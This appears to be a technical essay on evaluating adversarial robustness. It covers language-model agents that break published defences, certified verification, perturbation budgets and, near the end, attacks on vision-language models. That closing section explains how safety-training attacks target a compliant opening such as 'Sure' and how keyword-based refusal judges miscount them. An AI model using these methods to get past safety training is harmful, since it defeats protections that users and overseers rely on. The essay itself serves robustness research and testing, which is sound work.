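### Language-model agents as attackers

Much of the work in these cases was reading and repairing other people's code, which language models can also do. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure how well models do this. They narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 varied defences with public code, but most of that code wouldn't run even after a few hours' effort. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course.

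An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and act on the results, receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. It has to return altered versions of the images within that budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images falls below half its clean accuracy.

That cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The 2017 model from Mądry's group keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would narrowly count as unbroken. If some of the benchmark's defences are that robust, an agent may be unable to score 100%, however good it is.

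General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works in four stages, and counted how many of the 51 real implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each stage:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Get a useful FGSM step | 13 |
| Break it with a many-step attack | 11 |

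The agent failed on 29 of the 51 defences before it could try even a one-step attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions which that version didn't have. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agent never found the right repair. Tramèr and colleagues did their best work on this problem.

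Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported 79% and 30% for Claude Opus 4. Several agents together broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones.

Those are the newest published scores, but they are old for this field. The latest model in the benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's agents would probably do better, though nobody has published the figure. In the related area of attacks on language models, the agents in *Claudini* (2026) repeatedly modified and tested white-box attacks and came up with new algorithms that beat the existing ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* had reported as recently as October 2025 that human experts routinely outdid automated attacks on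 such models.

Automation would most obviously change what an engineer pays for an attack. In the March 2025 tests, each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At similar prices, an engineer could order a new tailored attack after every change to a defence, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, instead of reusing the last one. An agent also has no stake in the defence's success, though its owner could still stop it early.

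A successful attack by an agent would be as convincing as one by a person, because a short program can check the size of the perturbations and the model's predictions. A failed attack, however, might only mean that the agent could not get an old library to work.

### A fixed test or a tailored one

A fixed test such as AutoAttack takes little work to run and applies the same attacks to every model, but a defence can pass it without being robust. Tramèr and colleagues describe an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. AutoAttack's inventors had tested four of the thirteen defences, and in two cases AutoAttack only partly succeeded where the tailored attack broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't be run directly on defences that reject images, like the two detectors above.

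A tailored test is stronger when the attacker is skilled, but its score then depends on that skill. Many of the thirteen teams had tried to break their own defences and failed. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 43.9% on the mixup defence because further runs needed too much computation, and said that a lower figure was likely. If each model in a ranking had faced a different attacker, the ranking would partly reflect differences in the attackers' skill.

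The usual reply is that AutoAttack and adaptive attacks support different claims. Carlini quotes AutoAttack's inventors as calling the two "complementary". An engineer choosing between two networks with ordinary adversarial training needs the same test for both, and AutoAttack is a good one. An engineer who wants to claim that a new component resists an informed attacker needs to test it with attacks designed for that component.

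The Sabre paper wrongly treated AutoAttack as an adaptive attack. It described the defence as nearly as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones because AutoAttack had done no better than PGD, but the developers had never designed an attack for Sabre.

This reply seems right, but agents may blur the distinction it makes. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That claim is now too strong, even if some of the agents' successes needed little tailoring. A benchmark could test every defence with the same agent and the same amount of computation. The procedure would be fixed, but the agent would produce a different attack for each defence. Scores from different agents still wouldn't be comparable, and a defender could keep adjusting a defence until the benchmark's agent failed to break it.

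## Small networks where the true worst case can be proved

For some small networks, a verification program can prove that an image is safe, which no attack can do. The true robust accuracy then lies between the certified accuracy and the robust accuracy under attack. If those two numbers are close, the engineer knows the worst case almost exactly.

### Sixty-four undecided digits

In Croce and Hein's tests, the MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3 scored 93.96% under AutoAttack. The 10,000 test images divide up as follows:

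| Images | What is known about them |
|---|---|
| 162 | The model gets them wrong with no attack |
| 442 | AutoAttack found an adversarial example |
| 9,332 | A proof rules out any adversarial example |
| 64 | Neither the attack nor the proof succeeded |

The 64 undecided images are 0.64% of the test set, but they could be as many as one in eight of the images an attacker can break.

A weaker attack would have left a wider range. The model's developers had reported 96.38% under their own attack, which would leave 306 images undecided. The best single white-box attack in AutoAttack would leave 156, and the black-box Square Attack would leave 65.

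### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to prove that an image is safe is interval bound propagation (IBP), which works out the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. The network has one hidden layer with two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The wrong class's logit is h₁ + h₂ and the correct class's logit is always 0.25, so the margin is h₁ + h₂ − 0.25. On the original image both units output zero and the margin is −0.25. The image is safe if the margin stays below zero everywhere in the ball. IBP takes four steps:

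1. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 therefore lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin is at most 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.15.

The image is safe, but IBP can't prove it because 0.15 is positive. The unit h₁ reaches 0.2 only when the second pixel, x₂, is 0.4, and h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.6, so they can't both reach 0.2 at once. When both units are on, x₂ cancels out and their sum is 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2. The sum is also at most 0.2 when only one is on, so the largest true margin is −0.05.

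IBP is loose because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same pixels. The bounds in the second step were exact because an attacker can change each pixel independently. In a deeper network, each later layer starts from intervals that are already too wide and usually widens them further.

Engineers can partly avoid this by training the network to have narrow intervals. In certified training, the loss includes an upper bound on the worst case, often from IBP. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that, surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than IBP's has consistently given worse results. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise.

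### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the true worst case for several small networks. Mixed-integer programming is a standard method for problems in which some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. Here the whole numbers are switches, one per ReLU unit, equal to 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If a unit has input s, output h and switch b, and its input always lies between l and u, then four conditions describe it exactly:

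h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ s − l(1 − b)

When b = 0, the first and third conditions force h to be zero, and when b = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal s. The rest of the network is linear, and so are the limits of the l-infinity ball. A solver then searches the ball for a point where a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. A method with this property is called a complete verifier. IBP is incomplete because it can fail to prove that a safe image is safe.

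A unit needs a switch only if it is unstable, meaning some allowed changes turn it on and others turn it off. The number of unstable units strongly affects the running time. One MNIST network with certified training had 48,064 ReLU units, but on average only 312 were unstable at a budget of 0.1, and the solver took 46 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network a tenth of that size had 546 unstable units and took 136 seconds.

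For five MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image. The first four networks in the table share a design, and each had certified training for its own budget. The fifth had adversarial training with PGD. The figures are error rates, so the exact error is one minus the true robust accuracy:

| Training | Budget | Error with no attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Limit from earlier proofs |
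|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |

Excluding images that the network misclassified without an attack, PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images at the smallest budget, 0.1, and 43% at the largest, 0.4. It was most likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the ball. AutoAttack, which came out three years later, might have missed fewer.

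The earlier proofs were further from the true worst case than PGD in every row. On the network trained for 0.3, for example, the earlier proof and PGD were 12.33 points apart. Attacks that PGD missed account for 3.09 points of that gap, and the looseness of the proof accounts for the other 9.24.

For one MNIST network with 500 ReLU units and a different kind of certified training, the solver often reached its limit of 20 minutes per image, so the worst-case error is known only to lie between 14.36% and 30.81%. The solver settled almost every image for the largest network, which had 107,496 units, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. That network was easy to verify but not very useful, because it misclassified 73% of images even without an attack.

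### Splitting the problem into cases

Newer complete verifiers use better bounds than IBP and split the problem only when those bounds fail. In the two-pixel example, each unit's input s lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its output never rises above the straight line 0.5s + 0.1. Adding the lines for the two units gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 = x₁ − 0.3

The second pixel cancels, as it should. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, the margin is at most 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. This bound is tighter than IBP's 0.15 but still positive.

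The verifier now splits the problem on the first unit:

- **The first unit is off.** Then h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 0.2, so the margin is at most −0.05. This case is finished.
- **The first unit is on.** Then h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, and the line for h₂ still allows a margin of 0.05. The verifier splits again on the second unit. If that unit is on, the sum is 2x₁ − 1, and if it is off, the sum is x₁ − x₂. Both are at most 0.2, so the margin is at most −0.05.

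All the cases are negative, which proves that the image is safe. This method is called branch and bound. Two units have four on-off combinations, but the verifier needed only three final cases because it could discard a whole branch at once. Discarding branches early makes the method practical when there are hundreds of unstable units.

The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which computes straight-line bounds for many units at once on a graphics processor. It tightens the bounds by gradient ascent (the α part) and by using the condition from each split (the β part). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it came first among 13 tools. In the main track it settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and is a "vibe-coded"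 tool, meaning that an AI model wrote much of its code.

One set of 60 problems came from networks trained with recent certified training methods on CIFAR-10 and the larger TinyImageNet. The set was deliberately hard, as α,β-CROWN had already failed on 18 of the problems with 1,000 seconds for each. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

A verifier is software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. To catch these mistakes, the competition includes problems whose designers hid counterexamples that PGD would struggle to find. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs in floating point. If the margin is extremely close to zero, rounding can make the network violate a property that the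 verifier has proved. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Why verification is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, as Melis and colleagues note. Another set of competition problems makes the reason fairly easy to see by turning 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a network with one hidden layer. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

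Write 1 for true and 0 for false. That clause fails only if A and B are 0 and C is 1, so a single ReLU unit can detect the failure:

max(0, C − A − B)

This equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The network must also reject inputs between 0 and 1, so it uses the term x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. With v variables and c clauses, the hidden layer needs c + 2v units. The inputs range over an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 centered on the point where every input is 0.5. Some input in that ball produces a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was efficient on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

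NP-hardness doesn't mean that verification must take exponential time. But a polynomial-time verifier would prove that P equals NP, and that question remains open.

In practice, the difficulty of proving the worst case depends heavily on the network. The competition's vision transformers, for instance, had only two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%, and the l-infinity budget was 1/255.

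### Certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10

The highest published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255 appears to be 41.78%, reported in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023). A June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues lists nothing higher. The best robust accuracy under attack is 73.71%, almost 32 points higher.

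The best certified result comes from a SortNet, a design from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) that allows proofs with almost no extra computation. If no input value changes by more than ε, no logit can change by more than ε. The correct class's logit can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so an image is safe whenever the correct class leads by more than 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the lead must exceed about 0.063, which an engineer can check by running the network once.

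The design has to guarantee this limit. Khan and colleagues trained networks towards a similar limit but enforced it only at random sample points, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified.

The two record-holders are very different models, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure how loose the proofs are. Melis and colleagues provide a better comparison. They trained one seven-layer network with PGD, then used it as a teacher for a second network of the same design, which also had an IBP term in its loss:

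| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | No attack | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy record-holder, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| Seven-layer teacher, adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Seven-layer student, certified training | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet with generated images | 54.75% | – | 41.78% |

The record-holder's 73.71% is 37.87 points higher than the student's 35.84%. Of that gap, 31.72 points separate the record-holder from the teacher. Both were adversarially trained and tested with the same attack, but the record-holder is much larger and was trained on 300 million generated images. Another 5.30 points separate the teacher from the student, which differ only in how they were trained. The remaining 0.85 points are the student's undecided images, for each of which either the proof was too loose or the attack missed an adversarial example.

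Other networks with certified training have similarly small ranges. For three training methods compared in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 0.1 to 0.4 points above certified accuracy. One of the competition's networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49%, with 1.34% of images undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The range can be wider at smaller budgets, as with a larger network trained for 2/255 that had 14.33% of its images undecided.

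Loose proofs might matter more for the SortNet, because a safe image can have a lead smaller than 2ε. But its true robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy of 54.75%, so perfect proofs would close at most 13 of the 32 points between the two records. The remaining 19 must come from differences between the models or from attacks that overestimate the other record-holder's robust accuracy.

More data alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Altstidl and colleagues added a million generated images to the SortNet's training data and raised its certified accuracy from 36.50% to 41.76%, but with ten million images it reached only 41.78%.

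AutoAttack's overestimate of robustness is much harder to measure on large adversarially trained networks, because the proofs fail on them. The teacher's "about 0%" means only that α,β-CROWN couldn't verify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. About four of those ten can be expected to resist AutoAttack, but nobody knows whether they are safe. On the small adversarially trained MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact worst-case error, the error rate PGD found was just 0.71 percentage points too low. That small gap is reassuring, but the network had only 400 ReLU units and the budget was 0.1.

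The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that certified training produces different and less capable models. Making the student provable lowered its clean accuracy by almost 20 points. An engineer who needs a guarantee can get one for about 42% of CIFAR-10 images. The model with the record accuracy under attack probably classifies far more of them correctly in the worst case, but there is no comparable proof for it.

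## Whether images inside the ball keep their meaning

A certificate proves that a model gives the same answer for every image in the ball, but not that the answer is right for all of them. Testers give each attacked image the label of the original photograph and count any other answer as an error. This is fair only if no change within the budget ε can change the correct label, for example from cat to dog. Carlini and colleagues describe this condition as an assumption, and whether it holds depends on ε.

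### Where the budgets came from

The first justification for an l-infinity limit was based on how computers store images. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that digital images often use 8 bits for each colour value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. If every change is smaller than that, a classifier should treat the altered image the same as the original. The argument suits the l-infinity norm because the limit on precision applies to each value separately.

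The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" fooled an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest 8-bit step after the network had rescaled the image. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is eight such steps. A change that large survives when the image is saved, so the limited precision of image files doesn't guarantee that the image keeps its meaning.

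People can also see changes of this size. In a survey of 330 people, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used an image attacked at 8/255 as its example of a highly altered image. But someone who notices noise on a photograph of a cat will usually still recognize the cat. Today's budgets therefore rest on the claim that people would give the altered image the same label.

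Goodfellow and colleagues justified their MNIST budget of 0.25 separately. Nearly every pixel in these images is either ink or blank, so they expected a classifier to cope with changes of up to 0.25 in either direction, and they noted that people could easily read the attacked digits. But those changes were designed to fool a network, and an attacker who wanted to fool people would choose different ones.

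### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The team that trained the 2024 record-holder on CIFAR-10 also studied how far robust accuracy could rise. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. They used between 5 million and 100 million generated images, from generators of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic generated images, the main formula is

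L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. The fit put E at 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching even that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record-holding model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

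The formulas worked well at the scales the team could test. They suggested that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million weights then beat one with 267 million by about one percentage point, using the same training computation. The estimate of the ceiling is much less certain, because it is extrapolated to hundreds of millions of times more computation, and the data came from one family of networks and one training method. A better method could have a different ceiling.

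Scores have risen only slightly since. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) measured the record-holder's score at 74.1% and raised it to 76.4% with an add-on that classifies images by their distance from typical members of each class. The add-on masks some of its gradients, so Wang also attacked smoother versions of the model and ran Square Attack. Even if the whole gain is real, the model is still almost 14 points below the predicted ceiling.

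### What people saw in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected the ceiling existed because some attacked images no longer showed the right object. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three people and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then classified the clean versions.

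On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right, while GPT-4 got 44%. If the people were also right about the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. All three people belonged to the research team. Their accuracy was only 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones, so they also made mistakes on the clean ones. They missed between 11% and 15% of the clean images, depending on whether "25% lower" means a quarter or 25 percentage points. So 300 to 400 of their roughly 950 errors might have happened without an attack, perhaps because photographs 32 pixels wide are hard to recognise. The attack also targeted the network rather than people, so 90.46% isn't a worst-case score for people.

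The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people classifying it gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the l-infinity attack is flawed as a benchmark and that future attacks should produce only valid images. In the meantime, they proposed leaving the invalid ones out:

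| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Model, with people classifying the images it got wrong | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Leaving them out raises both scores by about six points, but the gap stays at 17 points. By the team's own test, 72% of the model's failures were on images that still showed the right object, so most of the errors the benchmark counts for this model are real.

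The corrected score is hard to use in a ranking because attacks on different networks produce different images, and people would have to check each model's failures separately.

The paper also goes too far in claiming that perfect robustness is impossible. A model could assign the label "horse" to every image in the ball around a photograph of a horse, even those in which people see a deer. If the balls around images of different classes don't overlap, such a model could score 100%, but some of its labels would be wrong.

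The follow-up evidence is limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort showed a lecture audience two photographs that he had attacked within 8/255. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as his model did. But he showed only two images, the audience chose from a short list of classes, and he was arguing for his own defence method.

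Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 networks and found limits to such agreement. They concluded that even the most robust networks still classify, with high confidence, a vast range of images that people wouldn't recognise. Only the most robust networks showed signs of human-like perception, and only for a few classes. An attack on a robust model can change what people see, but the model may still respond to most images very differently from people.

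### Digits that change for people but not for the model

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example: a change within the ball that alters an image's correct label but not the model's prediction.

Their automatic method starts with an MNIST test digit and searches the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations. It then alters the test digit to look like that one, within the budget. It doesn't use the model at all. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new label:

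| Budget | Automatic method | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The people agreed almost perfectly on ordinary digits, so careless labelling can't explain these results.

The team then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof correctly guaranteed that the model's label would stay the same, but the label stayed the same even when the digit had changed.

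If at least 26% of digits can become a different digit within a budget of 0.3, a model that always agreed with people would have to change its answer for those digits, so its robust accuracy could be at most about 74%. At a budget of 0.4, the limit is about 12%. The first limit is uncertain by about 12 points because it comes from only 50 digits. Even so, the MNIST model in the previous section has a certified accuracy of 93.32% at 0.3, so it almost certainly keeps some answers that people would reject.

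The purpose of a digit classifier is to read what people would read. This counts against the model's answer, although one could defend it on the grounds that the original digit may still be recoverable. If every pixel in the original were exactly 0 or 1, a program could undo any change smaller than 0.5 by rounding.

Adversarial training made this problem worse. On digits that people labeled differently after changes within a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 21 digits. Across a series of networks, training with a larger budget led to less agreement with people, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

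MNIST makes it easy to train such models because its digits are centred and tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit in this dataset is an 8, and it remains so under changes of up to 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

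For colour photographs, the risk that a change alters what the image shows increases well before the bound reaches 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and defences that aim to resist changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10. They also report that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, could use changes of 25/255 to reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 images. An engineer who raises the bound to make a test harder may therefore reward models for ignoring real changes in what an image shows.

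### Can a better distance solve the problem?

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on how much an image must change before people notice. None of the measures it tested matched people's judgements well. The closest was the 3-norm, which weights the largest changes more heavily than the l2 norm but less heavily than the l-infinity norm. Even in the 3-norm, the size of a just-noticeable change varied a lot from image to image.

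A distance computed from a neural network's internal signals may do better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a study in which people compared original and attacked images for several types of attack, and one such distance, LPIPS, correlated well with how noticeable the changes were. But a tester who uses LPIPS has to trust a second network, which may have its own weaknesses.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance, one that always puts two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any image correctly, by giving it the class of the nearest example.

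### Rotations, stickers and sparse changes

The ball also leaves out many changes that people would ignore. A slight rotation or small sideways shift changes some colour values by far more than 8/255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is an l-infinity change of 1, about 32 times that limit. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects among the attacks that no simple norm describes.

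Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured how far robustness carries over from one type of change to another. They trained the same CIFAR-10 network in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 images. Their l-infinity budget was 4/255, half the usual one. The rotation attack could turn an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels:

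| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l1 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Against l-infinity changes | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| Against l1 changes | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Against rotations and shifts | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | 82.5% |

Training against l-infinity changes improved accuracy under rotation by only three points.

Tramèr and Boneh use a simple artificial task to show why a model that resists one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another. Each input has one feature that usually reveals the class and many others that each weakly indicate it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands tiny changes to every value, but one large change can fool it. Adding up the weak features instead protects against one large change, but tiny changes to all of them can reverse the total. They prove that no classifier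 for this task can beat guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks. They don't claim that the proof settles the question for real images, which are more complicated.

Training against several attacks at once helps but has drawbacks. A network trained against both l-infinity changes and rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose the worse of the two for each image. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

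Scionis and colleagues found similar gaps in 2026 on more recent models. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for five of their CIFAR-10 models, at budgets of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1:

| Model, by the changes in its training | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, one of the strongest | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| l-infinity, small network | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
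| l2, small network | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| l1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| l0, which limits how many pixels change | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The two small networks are the fairest comparison because they share a design. The one trained with l2 instead of l-infinity scored 13.5 points lower under l-infinity changes but 37.8 points higher under l1 changes.

The sizes of the regions help explain the pattern. If an attacker spreads an l2 change of 0.5 evenly over all 3,072 colour values, each moves by about 0.009, well within the l-infinity bound of 0.031. An l1 bound of 12 lets the attacker turn four whole pixels from black to white, a change that l-infinity training never covers.

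### When a bad score carries over

These results support the concession by Carlini and colleagues that a good score within a norm may not carry over to more realistic attacks. They also claim that a bad score almost certainly does carry over, which is true whenever the realistic attacker can do everything the l-infinity attacker can. Someone who uploads an image file can set each pixel freely, so they can use any adversarial example in the ball, as well as images outside it.

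The claim can fail when the attacker has different powers, not greater ones. The network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on rotations scored 0.0% under l-infinity changes but 82.5% under rotations and shifts. The second figure is unusually trustworthy because the researchers tried every small rotation and shift on a grid instead of relying on gradients. The l0-trained model in the 2026 comparison also scored 0.0% under l-infinity changes but ranked first of 20 against changes to a few pixels. If an attacker can only tilt an object in front of a camera or put a small sticker on it, an l-infinity score could lead an engineer to reject the better model.

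The claim can also fail when the ball contains images whose correct label has changed, because a model that gives the new correct label is marked wrong. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, this could affect most of the test set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, people found 727 invalid images among the record-holding model's 2,629 failures, so a model that scores near zero still has a serious weakness. But a model with 92% robust accuracy would have only 800 failures, and an engineer would have to look at those images to know whether a higher score would be an improvement.

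## Worst-case tests of models that read images and text

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so a tester can check its answer against a label. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in free-form text. Its image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. A white-box attacker can still compute a gradient for every pixel and run PGD inside an l-infinity ball, but the test needs a different loss and a different definition of success.

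### The loss for a written answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the image x, the question q and the tokens it has already written. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, define the loss for an answer y of T tokens as

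L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, q)

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. If the model gives the three tokens of the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. An untargeted attack raises the loss for a correct answer, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for an answer the attacker has chosen.

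### Text has no ball of small changes

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only leave a token alone or replace it with another. Researchers can limit how many tokens an attacker replaces, but replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of robust text encoders, leaves out attacks on whole tokens because they often change what a sentence means.

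Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that can change by small amounts. A tester can define an l-infinity ball around these vectors, or around the model's later activations, and use gradients to search it for failures. But most points in the ball don't correspond to any text a user could type, so a failure there doesn't prove that a user could cause it.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, see an advantage in searching this wider region because some failures are easier to find among the internal signals than among possible inputs. They argue that a model that resists such attacks offers stronger assurance about its worst case. This assurance covers only text whose vectors fall inside the region the tester searched, and replacing one word can move a vector well outside a small ball.

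### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Tests of safety training often check whether an altered input can make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. A compliant reply can be worded in many ways, so attackers often try to make the model begin with a chosen opening, such as "Sure", and hope that the rest of the reply will comply.

The input with the lowest loss may not be the one that makes the model comply. Suppose one input gives the target opening a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05, but the model refuses after producing it. Another input gives the opening a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6, but the model starts with different words and complies. An attack that minimises the loss would keep the first input, though only the second caused the failure. Cross-entropy can cause a similar problem in attacks on image classifiers.

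Chen and colleagues point out that proofs have this problem too. A proof that a model won't begin with "Sure" rules out only the attacks that aim for that word. A more general guarantee needs a judge, meaning a separate program or person that reads the whole output and decides whether it is safe.

In their own attacks, the judge counted a reply as a refusal if it contained anything on a fixed list of refusal phrases, and as a successful attack otherwise. This rule counts gibberish as a successful attack, and a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. A reported success on generated text is only as reliable as the judge, whereas anyone can confirm a successful attack on a classifier by running the model and reading off the class.

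### Images that change the answer

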